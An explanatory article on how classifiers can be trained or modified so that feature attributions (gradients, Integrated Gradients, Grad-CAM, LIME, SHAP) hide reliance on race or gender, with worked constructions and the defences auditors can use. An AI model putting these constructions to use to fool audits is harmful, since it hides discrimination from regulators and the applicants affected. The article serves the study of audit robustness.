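# How models can be trained or modified to give misleading feature attributions

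## Feature attributions and who can tamper with them

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. A loan model's features might be income, debt and age, while a text classifier's are words and an image classifier's are pixels. People judging a model that someone else built can use attributions to check whether it relies on sensible features.

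Feature attributions are appealing because they can reveal flaws in a model that its accuracy hides. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. The attributions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

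That flaw was accidental, and nobody tried to hide it. But a developer who knows of a flaw can hide it instead of fixing it, by changing the model so that it makes almost the same predictions while its attributions highlight something harmless. This is called model manipulation. Manipulation techniques exploit particular properties of attribution methods, so those methods need to be explained first.

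### Logits, softmax and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, called a logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Suppose a loan model has two features, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The logit for "approve" is $3x_1 - 2x_2$, and the logit for "refuse" is 0 for every applicant. An applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5 gets logits of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into an 88% probability of approval. The probability depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 7 and 5 would also give 88%.

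The input gradient measures how fast the model's output changes with each input feature. For the "approve" logit it is $(3, -2)$, so the score rises by 3 for each unit of income and falls by 2 for each unit of debt. This toy model is linear, so the gradient is the same for every applicant, but in a deep network it varies with the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified using the gradient for deep networks on the grounds that, close to a given image, the network's score is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. The size of each gradient entry can therefore be used to rank the pixels, roughly as weights would in a linear model. They drew these sizes as a heatmap over the image, called a saliency map.

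Most gradient-based methods work on the logit rather than the probability. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) describe this as the usual convention in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit in a related technique because a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall.

### Methods that read the model's internals

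Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, sort attribution methods into two groups, those that typically need full access to the model's architecture and parameters and those that treat it as a black box. The input gradient is the simplest of the first group. Its attribution for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

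Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the feature, giving $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. For the applicant above, this is 3 for income and −1 for debt, which add up to the logit of 2. In a linear model, the product is the feature's share of the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the software encodes black as 0, this method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

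Both methods fail where the model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the model's only feature no credit for the output of 1.

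Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets its full credit of 1. Attributions from Integrated Gradients always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

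The choice of baseline can greatly change a feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets ½, but with the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, and the model is the same, so disagreement between attributions is by itself weak evidence of tampering.

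SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance. Smilkov and colleagues moved a short way from one image to another that looked identical to the human eye, and found that the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply along the way. They therefore take the average gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

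Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps on the photographs tested, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is for convolutional networks, image models that pass small filters over the picture. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. Averaging the gradient over a grid gives its weight $\alpha_k$, and the heatmap is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, the weighted sum with negative values set to zero. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for VGG, a standard image network, and the software stretches it over the whole photograph.

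Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and works backwards. At each layer it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the connecting weight), so the total stays the same down to the input. The dividing rule has several variants. Under one common variant, LRP reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without constant terms, as Sarpong and Commey note. Because the methods in this family are closely related, a change to the model that distorts one of them would probably disturb some of the others.

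### Methods that only query the model

The other family of methods needs no access to the weights. These methods feed the model altered versions of the input and record the outputs, so they work on any model, including one on someone else's server.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, goes through four steps. It makes many variants of the input, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each. It gives each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original. Then it fits a linear model $g$ to the results, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

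$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\, \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input it keeps, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of features in the explanation small. The output $f$ is normally the probability of the class or a yes or no. Data in tables has nothing to delete or grey out, so variants can come from adding random noise to every number. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) used this method to imitate LIME's queries. LIME is fast on a small model. With 5,000 variants, it explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds.

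KernelSHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are features. Call them $r$ and $u$, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The features can become known in two orders, $r$ first or $u$ first. The Shapley value of $r$ is the average of what it adds in each:

$$\phi_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{r\}) - v(\varnothing)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{r,u\}) - v(\{u\})\big)$$

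With $d$ features, averaging over every possible order requires evaluating $2^d$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a linear fit like LIME's gives exactly the same numbers if LIME's distance weights are replaced with a particular set of weights, heaviest on the subsets that are almost empty or almost full. KernelSHAP runs this fit on a sample of subsets.

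Most models can't run on an input with missing features, so the features outside $S$ need replacement values. Lundberg and Lee define the ideal $v(S)$ as the average output given the known features, then simplify by assuming that the features are independent of one another. KernelSHAP therefore replaces the missing features with values from a background dataset, whether or not those values are plausible alongside the ones it keeps.

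### A model that uses nothing but race

A minimal example of a model that a developer might want to disguise is $f(r, u) = r$. Here $r$ is a sensitive feature, meaning one whose influence the developer wants to hide, such as race, and $u$ is a harmless feature. Both are coded as 0 or 1. An output of 1 means that the bank refuses the loan, so the model refuses everyone with $r = 1$ and nobody else.

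The gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, gradient times input gives $(1, 0)$ as well, and so does Integrated Gradients from the baseline $(0, 0)$.

For the Shapley value, suppose that each feature equals 1 for half of the background data. With nothing known, the average output is $v(\varnothing) = ½$. Knowing $r = 1$ settles the matter, so $v(\{r\}) = 1$. Knowing only $u = 1$ leaves $r$ to the background data, so $v(\{u\}) = ½$, and with both known $v(\{r,u\}) = 1$. Putting these into the formula gives

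$$\phi_r = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac12\big) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_u = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - 1\big) = 0$$

The two add up to ½, which is the gap between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of ½.

All of these methods correctly give $r$ all the credit. At least with Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, the scores have to add up to a fixed total, so a developer who wants to hide this must move credit from $r$ to other features. The natural choice is a foil feature, a harmless one such as $u$ that the manipulated attribution presents as important instead.

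### The data manifold

Now suppose that $u$ always equals $r$ among real applicants, so they are all at $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$. To compute $v(\{r\})$ for an applicant at $(1, 1)$, KernelSHAP keeps $r = 1$ and draws $u$ from the background data independently of $r$. Half the time this produces $(1, 0)$, which matches no real applicant.

The set $\{(0,0), (1,1)\}$ is a toy version of the data manifold, the small part of input space where real data lie. Inputs outside the manifold are off-manifold, such as a photograph with grey patches or a loan application with a random number added to every field. Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static rather than a photograph. Anders and colleagues assume that the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and they expect this to hold for a wide range of machine-learning tasks.

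In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the Shapley calculation runs the model on mixtures of input and baseline, that some of these might look like nothing in the training data, and that this could produce artefacts. Slack and colleagues later tested whether LIME's artificial inputs also differ from real data. They used the COMPAS data, which record the criminal histories and risk scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They made LIME-style variants of the records, pooled them with the originals, and reduced everything to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. The artificial points still had a visibly different spread from the real ones.

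Accuracy on real data constrains a model only on the manifold. In the toy case, the developer can set the output at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to anything without changing any decision about a real applicant, but KernelSHAP will still use those outputs to explain how the model decides. A scaffold is an extreme version of this, a wrapper that sends real inputs to a biased model and an explainer's artificial inputs to an innocuous one.

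KernelSHAP could in principle stay on the manifold by filling each hole only with values that occur together with the known ones. In the toy case, knowing $u = 1$ would then imply $r = 1$, so $v(\{u\})$ would rise from ½ to 1 and each feature would get an attribution of ¼. This removes the phantom applicants but gives half the credit to $u$, which the model's formula doesn't use, and an auditor looking for racial bias may not want that trade. With many features, it is also hard to estimate which values occur together. Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers recommend independent filling for almost every purpose, while others object that it tests models at points where there is no data.

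Gradients have the same problem, even though they are computed at a real input. The entry for $r$ at $(1, 1)$ measures the effect of changing $r$ slightly while holding $u$ fixed, which moves the input off the manifold. Anders and colleagues make the general point that training determines how a classifier behaves along the manifold, whereas many attribution methods respond mainly to directions that leave it.

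### The developer and the auditor

The three papers on model manipulation describe similar scenarios, each involving a developer and someone who wants to understand the model's decisions. In Heo and colleagues' scenario, a developer submits an income-prediction model to regulators, who test its accuracy on held-out data and check its fairness by using attributions to see whether race is an important factor. A "lazy developer" who finds such a bias alters the model to hide it before submission instead of fixing it. Slack and colleagues describe somebody who wants to deploy a biased classifier for parole, bail or credit decisions, but must first let customers and regulators query it. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank that explains why it turned down a loan. The developers are hypothetical in all three papers, and none of the scenarios comes from a real audit.

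The auditor, meaning anyone who uses attributions to judge a model built by someone else, sees the model's accuracy and its attributions. The developer keeps the original model and the training data, so the auditor has nothing to compare the altered attributions with. The developer has to maintain high fidelity, the share of real inputs on which the altered model and the original give the same prediction. If fidelity drops, the model loses either the accuracy that the auditor checks or the biased decisions that the developer wanted to keep.

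A developer has reason to manipulate the model only if someone else runs the explainer, or might. If the developer computes the attributions and nobody can recompute them, the developer can simply make them up. Whoever runs the explainer needs the weights for the first family of methods but only query access for the second, and the manipulations in turn require different things of the developer. The auditor must also be relying on attributions instead of counting decisions by group, because a count of refusals by race would quickly expose $f(r, u) = r$.

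Earlier work on misleading attributions mostly altered the input rather than the model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) compares the two kinds of attack. An input attack slightly perturbs one input, such as a photograph, so that an unchanged model gives nearly the same prediction but a very different attribution. Model manipulation changes the model and leaves every input as it is, so that the attributions mislead across the whole dataset, including on whichever inputs the auditor examines.

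## Adding the same function to every class score

The simplest way to falsify a gradient requires no training and changes no prediction. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so a developer can add the same amount to every logit without moving any probability. The amount can be any function $g(x)$ of the input, and such a function has a gradient of its own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this gradient goes straight into the attributions. The proof takes two lines:

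$$\tilde P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

$$\nabla (S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

The first line holds at every input, including those off the data manifold, so fidelity is exactly 100%. The second line shows that the developer can add any gradient to the true one.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and two features, a sensitive feature $a$ and a harmless one $b$. Its logits are $(2a, 0)$, and the gradient of the first logit is $(2, 0)$, which correctly shows that only $a$ matters. Adding $g = 5b$ to both logits changes them to $(2a + 5b,\ 5b)$. The difference between them is still $2a$, so the probabilities don't change, but the gradient of the first logit is now $(2, 5)$, which makes $b$ look more important than $a$.

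A developer can also remove the real feature from the attribution entirely. Adding $g = 5b - 2a$ to both logits gives $(5b,\ 5b - 2a)$. The gap is still $2a$, so only $a$ affects the decision, but the gradient of the first logit is $(0, 5)$, which attributes the score entirely to the foil feature $b$.

Other methods fail in the same way if they explain the logit. For an input of $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both assign 0 to $a$ and 5 to $b$. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because the altered logit does rise by 5 between the baseline and the input. SmoothGrad returns $(0, 5)$, because the gradient is the same everywhere. LIME and KernelSHAP are unaffected as long as they query the probabilities.

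In an earlier paper, *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant image to every picture in a set of handwritten digits, then adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. The weights, predictions and raw gradients stayed the same, but gradient times input changed because the input had changed. By choosing a suitable constant image, they made a checkerboard appear in the attribution. This method requires control over how the inputs are encoded, while adding $g$ requires control of only the model.

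### Moving a Grad-CAM heatmap

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) tried the logit shift on a real image classifier. To a VGG19 network pretrained on ImageNet, they added one connection that sums the activations across all channels in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplies the total by 10, and adds the result to every logit.

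They then ran Grad-CAM on a few photographs. In one, the original network's heatmap highlighted a soccer ball, while the altered network's heatmap, computed from the logits, highlighted the top-left corner. It highlighted the same corner when they computed it for the class "maze" or used a photograph of a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities were the same for both networks.

The bright corner is a little surprising because Grad-CAM's standard formula averages the gradient over each feature map. The new connection should therefore raise the weight of every map equally and brighten every active area, not only the corner. Lerma and Lucas don't discuss this, and their evidence is a few pictures. One would expect a bright corner from HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients by activations cell by cell without averaging.

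In a network whose last layer is linear and has no constant terms, the cells of a class's HiResCAM map add up to that class's logit. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proved that adding the same matrix to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged, whatever the matrix is. In principle, a developer could therefore make the heatmap show any picture.

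If the final layer is linear, the developer can add the same numbers to every class's weights instead of adding a connection, which leaves the architecture unchanged. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes this for class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Adding a constant to the weights that link one feature map to every class strengthens or weakens that feature map's contribution to the heatmap without changing the probabilities.

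Further training wouldn't undo the change. The loss depends on the probabilities, which don't depend on $g$, so no error signal reaches the added connection. Lerma and Lucas note that the altered VGG19, trained from scratch with the same starting weights, would end up with the same parameters as the original. Other researchers have used a related idea on text, merging a second network into a language model.

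### Attributing probabilities or differences instead

The obvious reply is that the auditor should explain something that $g$ can't affect. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the algebra for probabilities. The gradient of a class probability is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

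Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit's gradient adds $\nabla g - \nabla g \sum_k P_k$ inside the brackets, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of the loss, $-\log P_c$, is unchanged for the same reason. The gradient of a difference between two logits is also unchanged, because $g$ cancels. In the example, the altered logits $(5b,\ 5b - 2a)$ differ by $2a$, with gradient $(2, 0)$. An auditor who uses any of these quantities removes the effect of $g$ exactly, without needing to know what $g$ was or whether anyone added it.

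But the gradients of probabilities shrink as the model becomes confident. With logits of $(2a, 0)$ and $a = 1$, the gradient of the first probability with respect to $a$ is 0.21. With logits of $(20a, 0)$ it is about 0.00000004, although $a$ now has a much stronger influence on the model. Single-precision arithmetic can round such a gradient to zero. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that Grad-CAM and similar methods may do better with logits, although their other paper shows that logits are vulnerable. They recommend probabilities for Integrated Gradients, which suffers less from saturation.

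A logit difference avoids both problems, since its gradient in the confident example is $(20, 0)$. With more than two classes, the auditor must choose what to subtract. Setpal and Liu subtract either a rival class's map or the average map over all classes, and prove that the result doesn't depend on the added matrix. Grad-CAM on probabilities already does something similar. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the resulting map, before the final ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes.

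Auditors can avoid this problem by computing attributions from probabilities instead of logits, but they don't do so consistently. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* reports that most Grad-CAM-type methods still use logits. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM software that uses probabilities, even though the original method uses logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found no clear convention among attribution methods. In its tests, Grad-CAM-type methods did better on probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and its relatives did better on logits. Whether the trick works on a given auditor may therefore depend on a default setting in a software library.

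### A fast ripple of tiny height

Srinivas and Fleuret give a second construction, which also changes the gradient of the loss. They add $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $m$ is huge. Sine stays between −1 and 1, so the loss changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but its gradient changes by $m\varepsilon\cos(mx)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the gradient by up to 10. If $x$ is the sum of many features, every component of the gradient can change by up to 10 at once.

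A ripple like this mostly produces noise rather than a chosen false attribution, because its slope swings from +10 to −10 when $x$ moves by 0.0003. The developer can avoid this with digital images, because their pixels take only fixed values. A pixel stored as a whole number from 0 to 255 and scaled to run from 0 to 1 moves in steps of about 0.004, or roughly six waves of the ripple. If the developer sets $m$ to about 9,613, exactly six waves fit into each step. The ripple is then zero at every value a pixel can take, and its slope there is always +9.6. By giving each pixel a ripple with its own height and sign, the developer could choose the false gradient pixel by pixel without changing the loss on any stored image.

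The original version adds the same ripple to the loss of every class, so the implied probabilities no longer sum to one and the result isn't a proper classifier. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) built a version that is a proper classifier in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. They study classifiers whose gradients steer an image generator towards a chosen class, so a wrong gradient spoils the image. Their classifier has two classes and 50 input features. They multiplied the true probability of one class by $1 + \delta \sin(n x_1)$ wherever that probability was below 0.7, and adjusted the other class's probability so that the two still sum to one.

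With $\delta = 1/n$, the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002 as $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000. The mean squared error of the gradient of the log-probability stayed at about 0.343. With a taller ripple, $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the divergence still fell, from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300. So a classifier's probabilities can become almost perfect while its gradients get worse, and explaining probabilities instead of logits doesn't avoid the problem.

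A limit on how sharply the model can curve rules out Srinivas and Fleuret's ripple, whose second derivative reaches $m^2\varepsilon$, or 100,000. If two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and the second derivative of their difference never exceeds $L$, then by a standard inequality from calculus, their slopes differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon L}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 1$, this bound is 0.045, compared with 10 for the ripple.

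Sahu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for classifiers. If the gradient of the log-probability and the sum of its second derivatives stay within certain bounds, a small divergence guarantees a small gradient error. They concede that typical deep networks may not meet all their conditions. ReLU networks have points where the gradient jumps and the second derivative doesn't exist.

Another comparison used two digit classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, one smooth and the other with kinks. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses were 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth network had much smaller gradients and steered the image generator better. Nobody had tampered with either network, so a difference in gradients between two similarly accurate models doesn't prove manipulation.

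An auditor can also remove the ripple by averaging gradients. SmoothGrad's usual noise is hundreds of times wider than one wave, so the upward and downward slopes cancel. For a ripple in one feature, completeness limits the change in the Integrated Gradients attribution to 0.002, the most that the ripple's value can differ between two points. The ripple therefore mainly distorts the raw gradient and gradient times input, while the logit shift also distorts SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients whenever they explain a logit.

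### Why ordinary gradients look meaningful

Saliency maps of ordinary networks often highlight the object in the picture, though we would expect them to look like nonsense if training leaves gradients this free. Srinivas and Fleuret spend most of their paper on why this happens.

Their answer starts from another way of reading the logits. Treat $\exp S_i(x)/Z$ as the probability of drawing image $x$ together with class $i$, where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total one. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax, so every softmax classifier has an implicit model of the images themselves. If the classes are equally common,

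$$\nabla S_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = i)$$

On this reading, the logit gradient points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class $i$. Adding $g$ multiplies the density of image $x$ by $e^{g(x)}$ for every class. That changes how common the image is under the implicit model, but not which class it belongs to.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradients look meaningful when this implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images. If so, a cat-shaped saliency map may reflect what cat photographs look like rather than which pixels made the network choose "cat" over "dog".

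To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second had an added penalty based on score-matching, a technique that fits a density using only its slopes and curvature. This penalty favours a log-density that is fairly flat at real images and curves downwards around them, so real images sit on peaks. Curvature takes a lot of computation, so they estimated it from how much the logit changed when they added a little noise to the image. The third had anti-score-matching, which makes the density worse by rewarding upward curvature, up to a cap. The fourth had a penalty on the size of the gradient and no explicit density objective.

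They checked the densities by starting from random inputs and following each network's logit gradient uphill to generate an image of a chosen class. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the generated images.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
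| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret then tested the attributions by setting the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measuring how well the network still classified the image. If small gradients identify unimportant pixels, accuracy should fall only slightly. It fell least for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and most for the anti-score-matched one. The first two might simply cope better with damaged images, so a second test used each of the four networks' gradients to select pixels to remove, then measured accuracy on the same ordinary network. The order was similar, and a repeat on the 10-class CIFAR-10 data showed the same pattern.

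In that second test, the gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This fits the hypothesis well, because gradients from other models can't have contained information specific to how the ordinary network classifies images, but they could show where the object was.

The experiment is weaker evidence that density is the cause. Score-matching includes a penalty on the size of the gradient, and that penalty alone produced more recognisable images than score-matching did. A later search over settings found a score-matched network that reached 85.64%, with 75.37% accuracy, so the ranking depends on tuning. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes its gradients to a good density model. Srinivas and Fleuret say they can't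 explain why ordinary training would align the density with the data. They suggest that the usual training algorithm may penalise large gradients implicitly.

They advise against using logit gradients except on score-matched or gradient-penalised networks. An auditor can avoid logit gradients, but the developer decides how the network is trained, and could train it in one of these ways and add $g$ afterwards. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses gradients to steer an image generator, cites the 2020 result as a reason to take those gradients from a classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs.

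In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later proposed a different explanation. They argue that gradients look sensible when a model reacts less to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it. This manifold covers only the parts of an image that help to identify its class, not irrelevant background. They trained networks to varying degrees of robustness and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator that estimates the slope of the data's log-density. The resemblance increased with robustness up to a moderate level, then fell along with accuracy. Networks with little or no robustness training were accurate, but their gradients didn't resemble the diffusion model's. A model can therefore be accurate without having its off-manifold gradients constrained, and other manipulations exploit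 this.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also supports the link with robustness. Among the 48 models it examined, the more robust ones generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients used to reconstruct images from the models.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of the density idea in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 copies of one architecture, ranging from pure classification to pure density modelling, and compared the attributions with maps of where people had clicked to mark the informative parts of a photograph. The match was best at intermediate mixtures, so some density modelling does seem to make attributions look more human, as the hypothesis predicts. The poorer match under pure density modelling is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it might seem,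 because a network trained that way never learns the labels and could hardly give good attributions for a class. The click maps also record which parts people find informative, so a close match doesn't show that the network relies on the same parts.

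## A loan model that hides gender behind a redundant feature

Training leaves a model's off-manifold gradients largely unconstrained. Anders and colleagues use a small example to show how a developer can exploit this. A bank scores loan applicants with logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability of approval. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so every man's total is at least 0.9 and every woman's is at most −0.8. If the bank approves applicants whose total is above zero, it approves all the men and none of the women.

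The gradient of the score is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination immediately. To hide it, the bank adds a third feature, the tax that the applicant paid. Under a flat tax rate of 40%, taxes always equal 0.4 times income, so the new feature adds no information. But it does mean that 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of that expression to the score without changing a decision. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times it:

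$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000 \cdot (0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$$

For a woman with income 1, gradient times input changes as follows:

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her features | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | |
| Original model | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Manipulated model | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |

Gender's share of the total absolute attribution falls from 90% to about 0.1%. Checking completeness doesn't expose the change, because both rows add up to her true score. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros gives the same numbers because the score is linear. Explaining the probability instead of the score removes the effect of adding the same function to every logit, but it doesn't help here, because it multiplies all three entries by the same number and leaves gender's share unchanged.

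The gender entry is still −0.9, but the bank has made it look small by adding two very large numbers that nearly cancel. An auditor who knows that taxes depend on income should find those numbers suspicious. To shrink the gender entry itself this way, the bank would need a feature that duplicates gender, such as a title of Mr or Ms. It could then move the weight of 0.9 from gender to title.

The manipulated model is also fragile. A woman with income 1 who paid 39.9% tax instead of 40% would score 0.2 rather than −0.8 and get the loan. Real tax bills vary by far more than that. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. Their applicants are synthetic because the licences of the two credit datasets they first used didn't allow them to publish the results.

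### Why images leave even more room

The applicants in this example lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, and (0, 0.4, −1) is perpendicular to that plane. The bank can choose the gradient in that one direction. Anders and colleagues prove that with high-dimensional data, a developer can choose nearly all of the gradient.

Suppose that the data lie on a smooth manifold of $d$ dimensions inside an input space of $D$ dimensions. Take a smooth classifier $g$ with a bounded gradient and any target attribution $h^t$, both scaled so that every entry is between −0.5 and 0.5. The theorem says that another classifier $\tilde g$ has exactly the same output as $g$ everywhere on the manifold, while its gradient satisfies

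$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(\partial_i \tilde g(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

at every point of the manifold. The left side is the mean squared error between the false attribution and the target.

The proof builds $\tilde g$ explicitly. Near any data point, choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the manifold and the rest point away from it. The remaining coordinates are zero on the manifold itself. Now define

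$$\tilde g(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d, 0, \dots, 0) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h^t_i\, x_i$$

with $h^t_i$ taken at the point $(x_1, \dots, x_d)$ on the manifold. For real data the sum vanishes, so the output doesn't change, but the slope in each direction away from the manifold is now whatever the target requires. The bank's trick is the same sum with a single term.

One set of coordinates usually can't cover a whole curved manifold, so the proof blends overlapping patches using smooth weights that add up to one. The slopes of those weights cancel, so the blend keeps the chosen gradient. The error comes only from the $d$ directions along the manifold, where the data fix the slope. Each of those entries is wrong by at most 1, so the average error over all $D$ entries is at most $d/D$.

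For images, $d/D$ can be small. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) puts the dimension of images of the handwritten digit 1 in MNIST, a standard set of digit images, at between 8 and 11, out of 784 pixels, so $d/D$ is about 1%. But the estimators it compares disagree widely, with results from about 8 to 85, and a dimension of 85 would make $d/D$ 11%. In the loan example, the plane gives a bound of 2/3, which is nearly useless. The bank succeeds there by making the component along the one free direction very large.

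The bound also needs a qualification, because the proof measures error in coordinates that follow the manifold, while an auditor looks at pixels. For example, a dataset might contain 784-pixel images that differ only in brightness, with all pixels rising and falling together, and the model might ignore brightness. Here $d/D$ is 1/784. But a target that gives every pixel a score of 0.5 points along the direction in which the data vary, and the developer cannot change the gradient in that direction without changing the model's outputs on the data. Any model that matches the original on the data must have gradient entries that sum to zero, so its error is at least 0.25.

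A target unrelated to how the data vary doesn't have this problem. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) note in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that a random vector has only about $\sqrt{d/D}$ of its length along the manifold. That is $d/D$ of its squared length, so the theorem's figure is about right for a typical target.

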